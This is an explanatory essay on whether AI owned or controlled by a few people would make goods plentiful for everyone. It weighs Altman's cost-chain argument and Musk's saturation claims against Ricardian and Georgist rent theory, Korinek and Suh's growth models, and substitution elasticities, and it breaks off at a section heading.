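# Would advanced AI controlled by a few people make scarce resources less scarce?

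## The claim and the assumptions it rests on

Some technologists hold that once artificial intelligence (AI) can do all human work, nearly everything will become plentiful for everyone, even if a few people own or command the machines. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in Stratechery in January 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if AI can do everything, then everyone can have everything, from food and clothing to any service they can imagine, so it may hardly matter who owns the robots. Elon Musk goes further and expects AI and robots to produce more goods and services by 2036 than people could consume, at which point money would stop mattering, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*. The investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

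### Scarcity, price and rent

Economists use some of the words in this dispute, including "scarce", more narrowly than technologists do. To an economist, a good is scarce when having more of it means giving up something else, so it has a positive price or somebody has to ration it. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, points out that a scarce good can still be fairly abundant, in which case its price is low but above zero. Korinek expects computing power and robots to stay scarce however many of them exist, because people will still have to choose what to use them for.

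Korinek also objects to the slogan that everything will get cheaper. Relative prices, the price of one good in terms of another, guide how resources are used. If a robot costs half as much housing as before, then a house costs twice as many robots. All goods can become cheaper relative to a family's income, but that measure only applies to people who have an income. A more careful version would be that goods made mostly with labour and computation will become cheaper relative to goods made mostly with land, energy and raw materials, and that people whose incomes hold up will be able to buy more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepted part of this in *Three Observations* in February 2025, predicting that many prices would fall dramatically while those of land and luxury goods might rise even more dramatically. Musk's forecast of deflation, a general fall in money prices, doesn't by itself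 show that people will be able to buy more, since money incomes can fall too.

The answer depends largely on whether anyone can make more of the inputs. Robots, chips and factories are reproducible factors, which people or machines can produce more of. Land, location and raw matter are fixed factors, which people can increase only very slowly, if at all. A reproducible factor can still be expensive for a time. Korinek writes that an Nvidia GB200 chip cost about $60,000 in 2024, partly because the capacity to make such chips was limited, and is certain that the same computing power will cost much less within a few years. While the shortage lasts, the seller earns a scarcity rent, which is income from the limit on supply, beyond the cost of providing the good. Competition from new factories can eliminate the rent on a chip, but not the rent on a plot of land in the middle of a city. Patents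 and copyrights can also create rents by restricting the supply of things that cost almost nothing to copy, which Korinek calls artificial scarcity.

The labour share is the part of the income from production that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. Thompson gives the traditional split as about 66% and 33%. Labour income is spread fairly widely because "everyone has exactly one brain", as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) write in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. But people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children.

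### Output, price and access

People who speak of abundance may mean that the economy produces more, that a particular good becomes cheap, or that more people can get it, and none of these guarantees the others.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses a small theoretical model to distinguish a low unit price from abundance. The model economy has a machine-made good, a good in fixed supply, and a general resource that people can either consume directly or turn into the machine-made good. As automation improves, the unit price of the machine-made good, q, falls towards zero. Song calls the good abundant only if total spending on it, qX, where X is the quantity people consume, also falls towards zero. If the unit price falls to a tenth of its earlier level and people consume twenty times as much, the good takes up twice the resources it did before.

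In Song's model, once demand for the machine-made good has settled, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of the remaining purchasing power and their share of the fixed asset. Someone who has almost none of either therefore gets almost none of the fixed good, however cheap the machine-made good has become.

Food is an everyday example. FAO (2026), the UN's food and agriculture agency, put the 2025 cereal harvest at 3,023 million tonnes, with records for wheat, coarse grains and rice, and found that world food commodity prices had fallen for five months running by January 2026. Yet *Two-thirds of global hunger concentrated in 10 conflict-hit countries* (Mishra, 2026) reports that 266 million people in 47 countries faced acute food insecurity in 2025, and that their share of the population surveyed had almost doubled since 2016. The example has limits, because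 the commodity index was only 0.6% lower than a year before and war kept many of the hungry from food that existed elsewhere. Shop prices also moved differently from commodity prices. UNICEF Canada reports that the average cost of a healthy diet, adjusted for local purchasing power, rose from $3.44 a day in 2021 to $4.28 in 2025, although the number of people who could not afford one fell from 2.97 billion to 2.69 billion.

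The gap between price and access was starker in the United States in the early 1930s, even though the country was at peace. Farm prices fell by 53% between 1929 and 1932, according to Spartacus Educational's *Agricultural Adjustment Act*. Over much the same years unemployment rose from 3.2% to 25%, and *Food 1929-1941* describes newly jobless workers watching their families go hungry. A 1933 New York Times editorial, quoted by the CUNY Urban Food Policy Institute (2020), described "unprofitable surpluses existing side by side with extreme want". The wider economy was shrinking, which is the opposite of what technologists expect from AI. Even so, lower prices did not help families whose incomes had fallen further than prices had.

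### Six assumptions

Several things have to be true before capable machines bring plenty to everyone:

1. AI and robots can do nearly all work.
2. Labour and know-how are what limit supply now, rather than matter or space.
3. Demand does not grow to absorb the extra supply.
4. The controllers, meaning the people who decide what the AI systems do, sell or give the output to others at prices near cost.
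5. Non-owners, meaning people with no significant stake in AI systems or other productive assets, have an income or an entitlement with which to obtain it.
6. Property, law and the obedience of the AI hold.

Thompson and Musk state the assumption about work outright, and Musk also states the one about demand. They say much less about the other assumptions, though the link between higher output and what an ordinary person can get depends mostly on those.

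The assumption about work combines two assumptions, that AI can do all human mental work and that robots can do all human physical work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the broad sense includes both, but many writers use the term for mental work alone. Korinek uses it that way and separately assumes that robots will match human physical work soon afterwards, while allowing that such robots will probably take longer than five years. The difference matters for scarcity because an AI that could write any program but could not lay pipes would make software plentiful without making plumbing much less scarce.

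Korinek writes the economy before the Industrial Revolution as Y = A·F(T, L), where output Y depends on technology A, land T and labour L. Land was the bottleneck because the population grew until the land could feed no more people. He writes the industrial economy as Y = A·F(K, L). Capital K, such as machinery, can multiply, so labour became the bottleneck, which is why wages rose so much. With AGI and capable robots, the formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where the machines M do whatever workers do. Every input that matters can then multiply, so no fixed factor limits output. But the formula leaves out land, and whether land can safely be left out is one of the main points in dispute. Korinek himself lists land, energy and raw materials among the things that may stay in limited supply, and Altman names the costs of energy and intelligence as present constraints.

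Musk's argument about demand relies on satiation, the point at which more of a good adds little or nothing to a person's wellbeing. Satiation is plausible for bread but much less so for positional goods, which people value because they rank above other goods or because few people can have them. Korinek's example is an original such as the Mona Lisa, because a perfect copy does not satisfy the wish to own the real one.

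The pricing assumption is easy to miss because people talk about falling costs as if they meant falling prices. Pass-through is the share of a fall in production cost that reaches buyers as a lower price, and it can range from none to all. Altman speaks of selling intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity, as Fortune (2026) reported, and he suggests in *Three Observations* that driving its cost as low as possible might do much to spread the benefits. In Song's model, low cost leads to low price only because new producers can enter freely until nobody makes a profit. Song concedes that market power can keep the price up even when the cost is close to zero. Korinek notes that this already happens with patented medicines, where many patients cannot afford drugs that cost very little to make. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that legal control over AI models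 may likewise earn rents even when their output is abundant.

The assumption about income is hard to reconcile with the one about work. Machines that replace all labour also remove the wages most people use to buy things. In the growth model that Korinek built with Donghyun Suh, wages collapse before automation is complete. Even if prices fall close to cost, a person with no income cannot pay them. The blogger Zvi made the same objection in *Dos Capital* in January 2026, arguing that anyone without enough capital would starve even as prices fell and quality rose. Musk offers a partial answer, a universal "you can have whatever you want" income, in Fortune's report of his remarks. Only the controllers themselves or a government able to tax them could fund that income or supply the goods directly.

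Zvi complains that economists assume property, law and obedience without noticing. Their forecasts depend on people keeping most of the capital, courts continuing to honour their claims to it, and governments collecting the taxes they impose. Thompson shares some of this doubt, finding it odd that such a capable AI would remain under human control and the property law of 2025. Growiec and colleagues confine their main conclusions to AI that stays aligned with human aims. They add that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether foreigners or an autonomous AI take the gains, because people in the country don't receive them either way.

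### Who "a few people" might be

"A few people" could mean several competing firms, one dominant firm, a government, or a single ruler. The claim is more plausible for some of these than for others, because prices, incomes and the rule of law all depend on who is in charge.

Competing firms come closest to what technologists seem to have in mind. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), five companies control the foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products run. When customers can switch to a rival, each firm has a reason to cut its price towards cost, so the pricing assumption does not depend on goodwill. How long the rivalry would last is uncertain. Growiec and colleagues expect winner-takes-most markets because software can spread almost instantly to all available hardware, and they suspect that AI companies currently charge low prices to grow quickly.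 Competition also does not give non-owners an income, but it leaves the state separate from the firms, so a legislature can still tax them and a court can still rule against them.

A single firm would have no competitor to force its price down to cost. It would charge whatever earned the most, which depends on what buyers can pay. A regulator could cap the price, as regulators commonly do for water and electricity companies, and a government could tax the profits to pay for incomes. Both remedies require a state that can make the firm comply. Kalash, in *The Abundance Paradox*, an essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, observes that most states lack the technical capacity and computing infrastructure to build frontier systems, so they would need the firm's cooperation. Kalash also imagines companies paying stipends to their users, whose livelihoods would then depend more on belonging to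 a platform than on being citizens.

A government that ran the AI could hand out food, housing or computing time as entitlements instead of selling them. The separate questions of price and income would then become one decision about who receives what. Citizens could influence that decision as long as they could vote the government out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes elections as the way people keep a government's goals in line with their own, and notes that a government can strengthen its control at the people's expense. Citizens would also have weaker legal protection against the government than against a firm, because the government can rewrite the law.

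Under a personal ruler even these checks are missing. The ruler decides prices and entitlements, and people hold property only with the ruler's permission. An obedient AI can then help or hurt everyone else, since it carries out confiscations as reliably as handouts. Zvi guesses that most small groups in such a position would share something while keeping control, though whether they would have any political incentive to share is disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against treating concentrated power as a disaster in itself, because the consequences depend on accountability and on whether others can contest decisions, and because spreading powerful AI widely brings its own problems.

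The people who own AI systems may also differ from the people who control them. The shareholders of a large company own its AI systems and receive the profits, while managers decide what the systems do. A government may direct systems it does not own, through regulation or emergency powers. Song's model tracks ownership and the income it brings, but Song acknowledges that control rights can matter beyond that income. If a country gave every citizen a share in the profits of AI without changing who controlled it, the dividends would be only as safe as the institutions that made the controllers pay them. People who owned no AI could still set taxes and prices in a country where voters kept control.

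## The case that AI would bring plenty whoever controls it

Altman and Musk both expect AI to make most things cheap or free. Altman argues that cheap machine labour will lower the price of nearly everything people buy, while Musk expects robots to produce more than people can want. Neither explains very well why it would not matter who controls the machines. The best reason is that if output grew much larger, a small share of it would be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

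### Altman's argument from costs

Altman (2021), in *Moore's Law for Everything*, wrote that people can afford a good life if they get more money or if prices fall. He thought falling prices were the best way to make a society richer because they help everybody. The title refers to Moore's Law, the computer industry's long record of doubling the power of a chip about every two years without raising its price. Altman asked readers to imagine the cost of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years. At that rate, something that costs $1,000 today would cost about $31 in ten years.

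He admitted that housing, health care and higher education had recently become much more expensive in the United States, even as televisions, computers and entertainment had become cheaper. He expected AI to change this because "labor is the driving cost at many levels of the supply chain", and AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. For example, if robots built a house "on land you already own", using solar power and materials they mined and refined on site, the house would cost little more than the rent of the robots. That rent would also fall once robots built other robots. The example favours his case because the owner does not have to buy land, materials or electricity.

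In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) extended the argument to the whole supply chain. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots would then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which would build chip factories and data centres. As data centre construction became automated, Altman expected the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity.

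That leaves energy as the main expense. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked what would do most to increase computing power, and Altman answered "electrons". He expected natural gas to ease the electricity shortage at first, and fusion and solar power to dominate in the long run.

Cowen also asked about household bills. Altman bet that food prices would fall, and said he would be very disappointed if they hadn't within a decade. Cowen expected people to spend more on health care because new treatments would keep them alive longer, whereas Altman thought that cures and cheap treatments would replace expensive care for chronic illness. Housing, though, "just looks super hard" to Altman, who saw no direct way for AI to make homes cheaper soon.

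Altman's 2021 list of things that would get cheaper included housing, but by 2025 he was no longer predicting that everything would, at least not soon. Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter* reports that he called AI "massively deflationary" and suggested that by the end of 2026, between $100 and $1,000 of computing could produce software that had once taken a team a year. He made a similar exception there for areas where government or social policy stands in the way, such as building houses in San Francisco.

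### Musk's argument from quantity

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made his case to the investor Larry Fink at Davos in January 2026, in an interview the World Economic Forum published. He said economic output would be the average productivity of a robot multiplied by the number of robots, and he expected more robots than people. In what he called the benign scenario, the robots would "saturate all human needs" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *More Robots Than People*), and nobody would be able to think of anything else to ask for. By June he was predicting that AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans" (Fortune, 2026).

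His forecast about money follows from this. In an earlier interview covered by Fortune (2025), Musk described money as a "database for labor allocation", a way of directing people's work. He argued that people would no longer need the database if machines did the work and satisfied every need. But people also use money and prices to allocate land, energy and the use of machines. Musk told Fink that electrical power was the limiting factor for AI, and that the world might soon make more chips than it could power. As long as electricity limits what AI can do, somebody has to decide who gets it, through prices or rationing.

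Musk said at Davos that the gains from AI would spread to ordinary people naturally, because AI companies would seek as many customers as possible, the cost of AI was falling quickly, and freely available models were perhaps a year behind the private ones. This argument depends on competition between firms, so it does not apply if a single firm or a ruler controls AI. It also assumes that customers can pay.

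In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk proposed that the Treasury send people cheques. When the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, objected that this would cause inflation, Musk replied that inflation depends on the ratio of money to goods, so a government can create money without raising prices if output grows faster. His reasoning about inflation is sound. If output and the money supply both grew tenfold, average prices could stay roughly the same, and the government could give the new money to the public. But the cheques would only help if the owners of the robots accepted money for what the robots made. If money had stopped mattering to the owners, as Musk predicts, a cheque would not oblige them to hand over anything.

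Earlier in the interview, Minton Beddoes had asked Musk whether his companies would sell their robots or use them to produce goods and services themselves. He answered that it would be vanity to think he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself, and that people should try to give it good values. The political economists Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) complain in *The billionaire who did away with money* that he replied to a question about ownership in the next few years with a prediction about superintelligence. His answer also changes the claim, because if no human is in charge by 2036, abundance depends much more on whether the AI cares about people than on how generous or greedy its owners are.

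### The cost-chain argument

The price of a bicycle illustrates Altman's reasoning. The shop that sells it pays its staff, its landlord and the manufacturer. The manufacturer pays workers and buys steel tubes, electricity and machines. The steelmaker also pays workers, and buys ore, fuel and a furnace that another firm's workers built. Someone who traced these payments back far enough would find mostly wages, with some payments for natural resources and some profit for the owners at each stage. Machines that replaced workers everywhere would therefore cut costs at every stage, including the cost of the machines themselves, and save far more than the bicycle factory's wages.

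Suppose that 95% of a product's price pays for labour and other reproducible inputs, and 5% pays for natural resources. If the cost of the reproducible inputs falls by 90% and the price of the resources does not change, a product that cost $100 would cost $9.50 plus $5, or $14.50.

The unchanged resource price is an assumption. Cheap manufacturing could raise demand for metals and land, and so their prices, while better mining machines could make metals cheaper to extract. The table shows how much the assumption matters for products with different resource shares, if the reproducible part of the cost falls by 90% in every case.

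| Natural resources as a share of a $100 price | New cost if resource prices stay the same | New cost if resource prices double |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14.50 | $19.50 |
| 20% | $28 | $48 |
| 50% | $55 | $105 |

The argument is hard to overturn for a product that uses few resources, because resource prices would have to rise about eighteenfold to wipe out the saving. A doubling of the land price would be enough to wipe it out for a house on an expensive plot. Even if labour and machines were free, the first product in the table would still cost $5, so its price could not keep halving every two years unless the resources also became cheaper.

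The tax economist William Gale raised a different objection in a seminar with Altman about Altman's essay, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Some work hardly becomes more productive. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, yet barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so haircuts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Gale expected it to slow progress in health care and education, which involve a lot of human contact. A robot that could cut hair would solve the problem in barbering, so the objection applies only to work that machines cannot do or that customers want a person to do. Altman said at the seminar that he expects a large class of jobs where people want a connection with another human.

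Robots may also take longer to become cheap than software has. The economist Ioana Marinescu agrees with Musk that full automation is coming, but doubts it will arrive within the 10 to 20 years he predicts. In *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, she told Rogelberg (2026) that robots remain expensive and highly specialised. She added that people have been improving machines since the Industrial Revolution, and that progress in such an old technology tends to get harder.

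A bigger gap in the argument is that the 95% in the example includes the owners' profit at each stage, which cheap labour does not reduce by itself. Competition might reduce it, and Altman told Cowen that he expects margins to fall dramatically on most goods and services. But a firm without rivals could keep the price close to $100, and a person with no income could not pay even $14.50. The cost-chain argument is a good reason to expect low production costs for many goods, but it does not show who could get them.

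### The small-share argument

People without wages could still live well if they received a small part of a very large output. If output per person grew a hundredfold, one per cent of the new total, divided equally, would give everyone today's average income. In general, if output per person grew by a factor of g, the share needed would be 1/g.

How soon that might happen depends on how fast the economy grows. In the GovAI seminar, Korinek restated Altman's forecast as an economy that doubles every two years, which he called a radical change from today's growth rates. The table compares that pace with growth of 2% a year, assuming a constant population.

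| Growth in output per person | Share that gives everyone today's average income | Time needed if output doubles every two years | Time needed at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 7 years | 116 years |
| 100 times | 1% | 13 years | 233 years |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 20 years | 349 years |

For the argument to hold, the controllers would need to give up very little. If output grew a hundredfold and they gave away 1% of it, they would still have 99 times as much as the whole world produces now, and their lives would hardly change. Most of them could even refuse to give, since one of ten groups with equal shares could provide the whole 1% by giving away a tenth of its share. They would not need to be kind either, since a controller might give to protect its reputation or avoid unrest.

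A weak state might also be enough to support everyone. Musk told The Economist that he pays about 45% tax on his stock options and expects to pay "many trillions" eventually. A government that could collect only a small fraction of that rate from the owners of AI could still provide for everyone if growth had been fast enough. This is the strongest reason to think ordinary people could be comfortable under almost any controller.

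Still, non-owners would depend on the controllers to give them something. The controllers are more likely to give up a little than a lot, but if they refused, non-owners would have no way to claim a share. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist, told Rogelberg that even if everyone agreed that people needed a basic income, finding the political will to pay for one would be a separate problem. A controller with unlimited ambitions might also regard giving up 1% of output as a real loss.

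The calculation divides 1% of the world's output among everyone in the world, but a government that taxes AI companies would probably spend most of the money on its own citizens. People in countries without AI companies would depend on foreign aid or on the generosity of foreign owners.

The gift would also have to be enough to pay for goods in fixed supply, such as well-located land, even if their prices rose. A household might spend $20,000 a year, with $6,000 going on rent for land in a good location and $14,000 on reproducible goods. If the price of those goods fell by nine tenths, they would cost $1,400. A payment of $20,000 would then cover everything the household had before, unless the rent rose above $18,600, about three times its old level. If the rent rose tenfold, to $60,000, the household would have to move somewhere cheaper, although it could buy far more clothes and appliances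 than before. The controllers could avoid this problem by giving people homes as well as money, but they would then be giving up well-located land, which they could not make more of.

Some people accept that everyone would be comfortable but dislike the society that would result. Talent is hard to buy at present because very able people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care about things other than pay. A newcomer with little capital can therefore sometimes beat a rich incumbent. Once AI does the work, anyone with enough money can run as many copies of the best system as the available computers allow. People who start without capital could then no longer earn much by working or overtake the rich through ability, and the ranking of families by wealth when AI arrived might last indefinitely.

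This fear may be exaggerated. New technology has unseated many elites that thought themselves permanent, and heirs who spend their fortunes would gradually lose ground to those who save. But if the fear is justified, it weakens the small-share argument. A state that no longer needed people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to look after them, and they would have less power to demand help, so their comfort would depend on goodwill lasting for generations.

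### Altman's own conditions

Altman thinks that whether plenty reaches everyone depends on what governments do. *Moore's Law for Everything* opens with his warning that power will shift from labour to capital, and that "most people will end up worse off than they are today" if public policy does not adapt. When Korinek asked him in 2022 how to make growth inclusive, he answered "Make everybody an owner", the idea behind the national equity fund he had proposed. He said that about half of Americans owned no shares or land, and that technology would naturally push against wider ownership. He also told the audience to take his predictions about technology more seriously than his ideas on economics and policy, which he called "probably bad".

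He has repeated the warning since. In February 2025 he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", as Fox Business reported, and that early intervention might be necessary. By March 2026 he was saying that nobody knew what to do about it, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The next month OpenAI argued in a policy paper that the American tax code, labour market and safety net were dangerously unprepared for superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that the company compared the scale of the reforms it wanted to the New Deal of the 1930s.

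Altman also thinks it matters who has control. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he listed "good governance", plentiful intelligence and plentiful energy as conditions of abundance. He wrote that once superintelligence is safe, the next aim should be to make it cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

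## The case that scarcity would move to things in fixed supply

The cost-chain argument weakens if natural resources become more expensive, as some economists expect. When everything else becomes easier to produce, people can offer more for the things nobody can produce, and the owners of those things can charge more. AI would then shift scarcity from labour towards land, minerals, energy and status.

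### Ricardo and George on rent

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), explained rent with three grades of farmland. The same labour and capital produce 100 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) on the best land, 90 on the second grade and 80 on the third. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population needs the second grade as well, a farmer does equally well paying 10 quarters in rent for the best land or farming the second grade rent-free, so the owner of the best land can charge 10. When farming spreads to the third grade, the rent on the best land rises to 20, although its owner has done nothing to improve it.

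Ricardo thought that better farming technology lowered rents at first. If an improvement lets the best two grades of land feed everybody, farmers abandon the third and rents fall. Rents recover after cheaper food has led to a larger population. By this reasoning, an AI that greatly raised crop yields could make farmland cheaper as long as demand for food stayed the same.

Henry George, an American journalist and reformer, argued that labour-saving inventions would raise rents even if the population did not grow. In *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, a chapter of his 1879 book *Progress and Poverty*, he wrote that people use the labour they save to produce more of something else, and that everything they produce needs land, so a sewing machine raises rents as surely as a steam plough does. He described a rich man in his city who had once boiled his own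 beans but now kept a town house covering a whole block, several country houses and a stud of racehorses. George reckoned the man needed at least a thousand times as much land as when he was poor.

In George's numerical example, the worst land in use yields 20 and earns no rent. An invention then saves a tenth of the labour and capital, so land that used to yield 18 now yields 20 for the same labour and capital. Displaced workers compete for jobs, production spreads to the poorer land, and the owners of the better land can charge a rent of 2. Wages stay the same and the landowners get the whole gain. George admitted that this was the simplest case. If there were enough land of grade 19 to employ everyone, landowners would get half the gain, and workers and investors the other half.

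He then imagined machines that made labour unnecessary. In that case "rent would take everything", and anyone without land would live on the charity of landowners.

George also believed, wrongly, that rising rents were already holding wages down to a bare living. Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. But machines still needed workers then, so labour remained scarce and employers had to pay for it. George's extreme case, in which machines no longer need workers, is the one that matters for AI.

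### Land when machines do the work

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) models an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Adding a machine lowers wages, and the owners of other inputs, such as factories and land, gain exactly what workers and the owners of existing machines lose. The later effects depend on whether the supply of those other inputs can grow too. If factories and equipment grow along with the robots, wages may end up no lower than before, and the economy can keep growing. If production also needs land, which is in fixed supply, firms compete for it and drive up its price. Real wages then fall, and landowners absorb all the gains.

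Land can also make workers worse off through their housing, even if production does not need land and wages hold up. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city whose jobs are in the centre. People who have grown rich from their assets take the homes near the centre, so workers move to the outskirts and spend longer commuting, although their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before.

In a June 2026 conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that ordinary houses would gain value in this way. He argued that a house is valuable because its land is close to other people, which will matter much less when people are no longer the main input to production. Trammell added that the rich won't bid up the price of ordinary houses either. Things in limited supply earn a rent only if somebody with money wants them. A suburban plot could therefore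 become cheaper while a mine, a site with good access to power or a house in the most fashionable district became more expensive.

The winners may also change over time. Korinek (2021) expected skilled workers and the owners of existing capital to gain in the short run, because both would be scarce until the economy adjusted. In the long run, he expected the gains to go to the owners of land and energy. He and Stiglitz point out that a government could tax gains from land without reducing production, since the tax would not shrink the supply of land.

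### Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out how factors in fixed supply affect growth and wages. They combine all such factors, including land, minerals and sunlight, into one quantity, M. (M meant machines in Korinek's formula for the AGI economy, but here machines, including chips, are part of capital, K.) They suggest that matter or energy may be the ultimate source of scarcity in the longer term.

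Once machines can do every task, including physical work, output is

Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1−α)

where A and L again stand for technology and human labour, and machines add to labour as they did in Korinek's formula. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to machines and workers combined, and the owners of M receive the rest.

In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. Differentiating the formula with respect to L gives the wage, w, and differentiating it with respect to M gives the return on a unit of the fixed factor, Q:

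w = αA(K + L)^(α−1) M^(1−α)

Q = (1−α)A(K + L)^α M^(−α) = (1−α)Y/M

A unit of capital earns the same as a unit of labour. Since α is less than one, the exponent on K + L is negative in the first equation and positive in the second. More machines therefore lower the wage and raise the return on M, the fixed factor. The table shows both effects when α is 0.9, which means M earns 10% of income.

| Growth in K + L | Growth in output | Growth in the return on M | Change in the wage |
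|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.9 times | 7.9 times | down 21% |
| 100 times | 63 times | 63 times | down 37% |
| 1,000 times | 501 times | 501 times | down 50% |

These wages are measured in goods in general, and they fall much further when measured in land or minerals. In economists' terms, scarcity moves to the fixed factor in the sense that a day's wage buys a tenth as much of it after a tenfold rise in K + L.

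In this model, the owners of M still receive only 10% of income throughout. Most of the rest goes to the owners of machines, because machines come to outnumber workers. If workers made up half of K + L at the start, their share of income would fall from 45% to 4.5% after the tenfold expansion.

The fixed factor also ends growth if technology stands still. Korinek and Suh's economy would otherwise grow by 18% a year indefinitely after full automation. With the fixed factor, each new machine earns less than the last, and people stop adding machines when the return only just covers wear and tear (10% a year in the paper's main simulations) and the reward they want for waiting (4%). But that point could be a long way off. If machines earned 28% a year when full automation arrived, K + L would have to grow 1,024-fold before the return halved to 14%, and by then output would have grown 512-fold.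 In this model, a fixed factor with a small share can therefore cut wages without preventing an enormous increase in production.

Korinek and Suh also simulated a slower path, in which AI takes over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finishes. Without a fixed factor, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. When the fixed factor earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years labour stops being scarce, meaning that a worker earns no more than a machine. Some tasks are always left to people, but the fixed factor makes investment less rewarding, so the stock of machines grows too slowly to keep human work valuable. The simulation holds A constant, so automation is its only kind of progress. Real economies also find better ways of using what they have, so the dates are not a forecast.

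The same paper has a more hopeful result. If machines also do research, A rises, and every input becomes more productive. Growth starts to feed on itself once

Γ / ((1−Φ)(1−θ)) > 1

where Γ is the automated share of research, Φ is the automated share of production, and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. If it does neither, θ is zero, and automating half of research and 60% of production is enough. Wages then rise along with output, although workers' share of income shrinks. On paper, output becomes infinite within a limited time, which is possible because this version of the model has no fixed factor.

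Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to slow both production and research eventually, but they write that a model combining the two effects is beyond the scope of their paper, so it does not settle which effect would be stronger. The wage equation does show how much progress would keep wages from falling. When α is 0.9, a tenfold rise in K + L leaves wages unchanged if A rises by 26%. If the number of machines doubled every year, A would have to grow by about 7% a year.

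### How easily other inputs can replace the fixed one

In the formula for Y, Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution between the fixed factor and everything else at exactly one. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes when it is above one and complements, like a driver and a lorry, when it is below one. At exactly one, more machines can always make up for a lack of land, though less and less well.

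A simple calculation shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that a fixed factor earns 5% of income, and that the quantity of all other inputs, X, grows a hundredfold. At an elasticity of one half, with every quantity starting at 1, the formula for output is

Y = 1 / (0.05/M + 0.95/X)

When X reaches 100 and M stays at 1, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or 16.8. Output cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however large X becomes. The table compares these results with those for higher elasticities.

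| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in output | Fixed factor's share of income | Change in pay per unit of other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 times | 0.5% | down 4.5% |
| 1 | 79 times | 5% | down 21% |
| 0.5 | 16.8 times | 84% | down 97% |

The last column shows the pay of workers who compete with machines. At an elasticity of two, they keep nearly all of their wage and the fixed factor hardly matters. At one half, their wages almost disappear and the fixed factor's owners receive most of the income, which is close to what George predicted. Even then, the economy produces nearly 17 times as much as before, so about 6% of output would give everyone today's average income, compared with 1.3% at an elasticity of one. That income would, however, buy far less of the fixed factor than it does today.

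No one can observe the elasticity of an economy that does not exist yet. It probably differs between uses and is likely to be lower in the short run. A factory that runs out of copper may have to stop, but over several years engineers can redesign its products to use aluminium.

Better technology can raise the limit on output by making each unit of the fixed factor produce more. Doubling the electricity a solar panel produces from the same area is much like doubling the land. At an elasticity of one half, making the fixed factor twice as productive would raise the ceiling on output from 20 to 40 times its starting level. Output would rise from 16.8 to 29 times that level, and the fixed factor's share would fall from 84% to 72%. If the fixed factor became a hundred times as productive, matching the growth in everything else, output would grow a hundredfold and the share would return to 5%.

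High rents would encourage inventors to look for such improvements. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if the elasticity is below one, land takes a growing share of income, so saving land becomes more and more profitable. Eventually, they argue, all technological progress saves land, and the pace of that progress sets the economy's growth rate. AI that could do research might speed this up.

Epoch AI replies that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, the shortage of land and energy pushes wages down again. Even food could become expensive, because a large enough population of AIs would bid up the price of farmland to use it for computers. Epoch AI guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs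 to survive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

The calculation about atoms proves that there is a limit, but not that the economy will get near it this century. Epoch AI itself thinks that technology is still far from its limits and that wages could rise for many years after AGI. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published by the research group Forethought, Trammell writes that the most straightforward models predict higher wages after full automation. Unless robots are better than people at everything by the same margin, people can specialise in what they do relatively well and trade with the rest of the economy. But he also thinks wages could fall to zero if other inputs are scarce enough. Epoch AI agrees that people can always find something to sell, but says they may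 not earn enough from it to buy food.

### Goods that depend on rank

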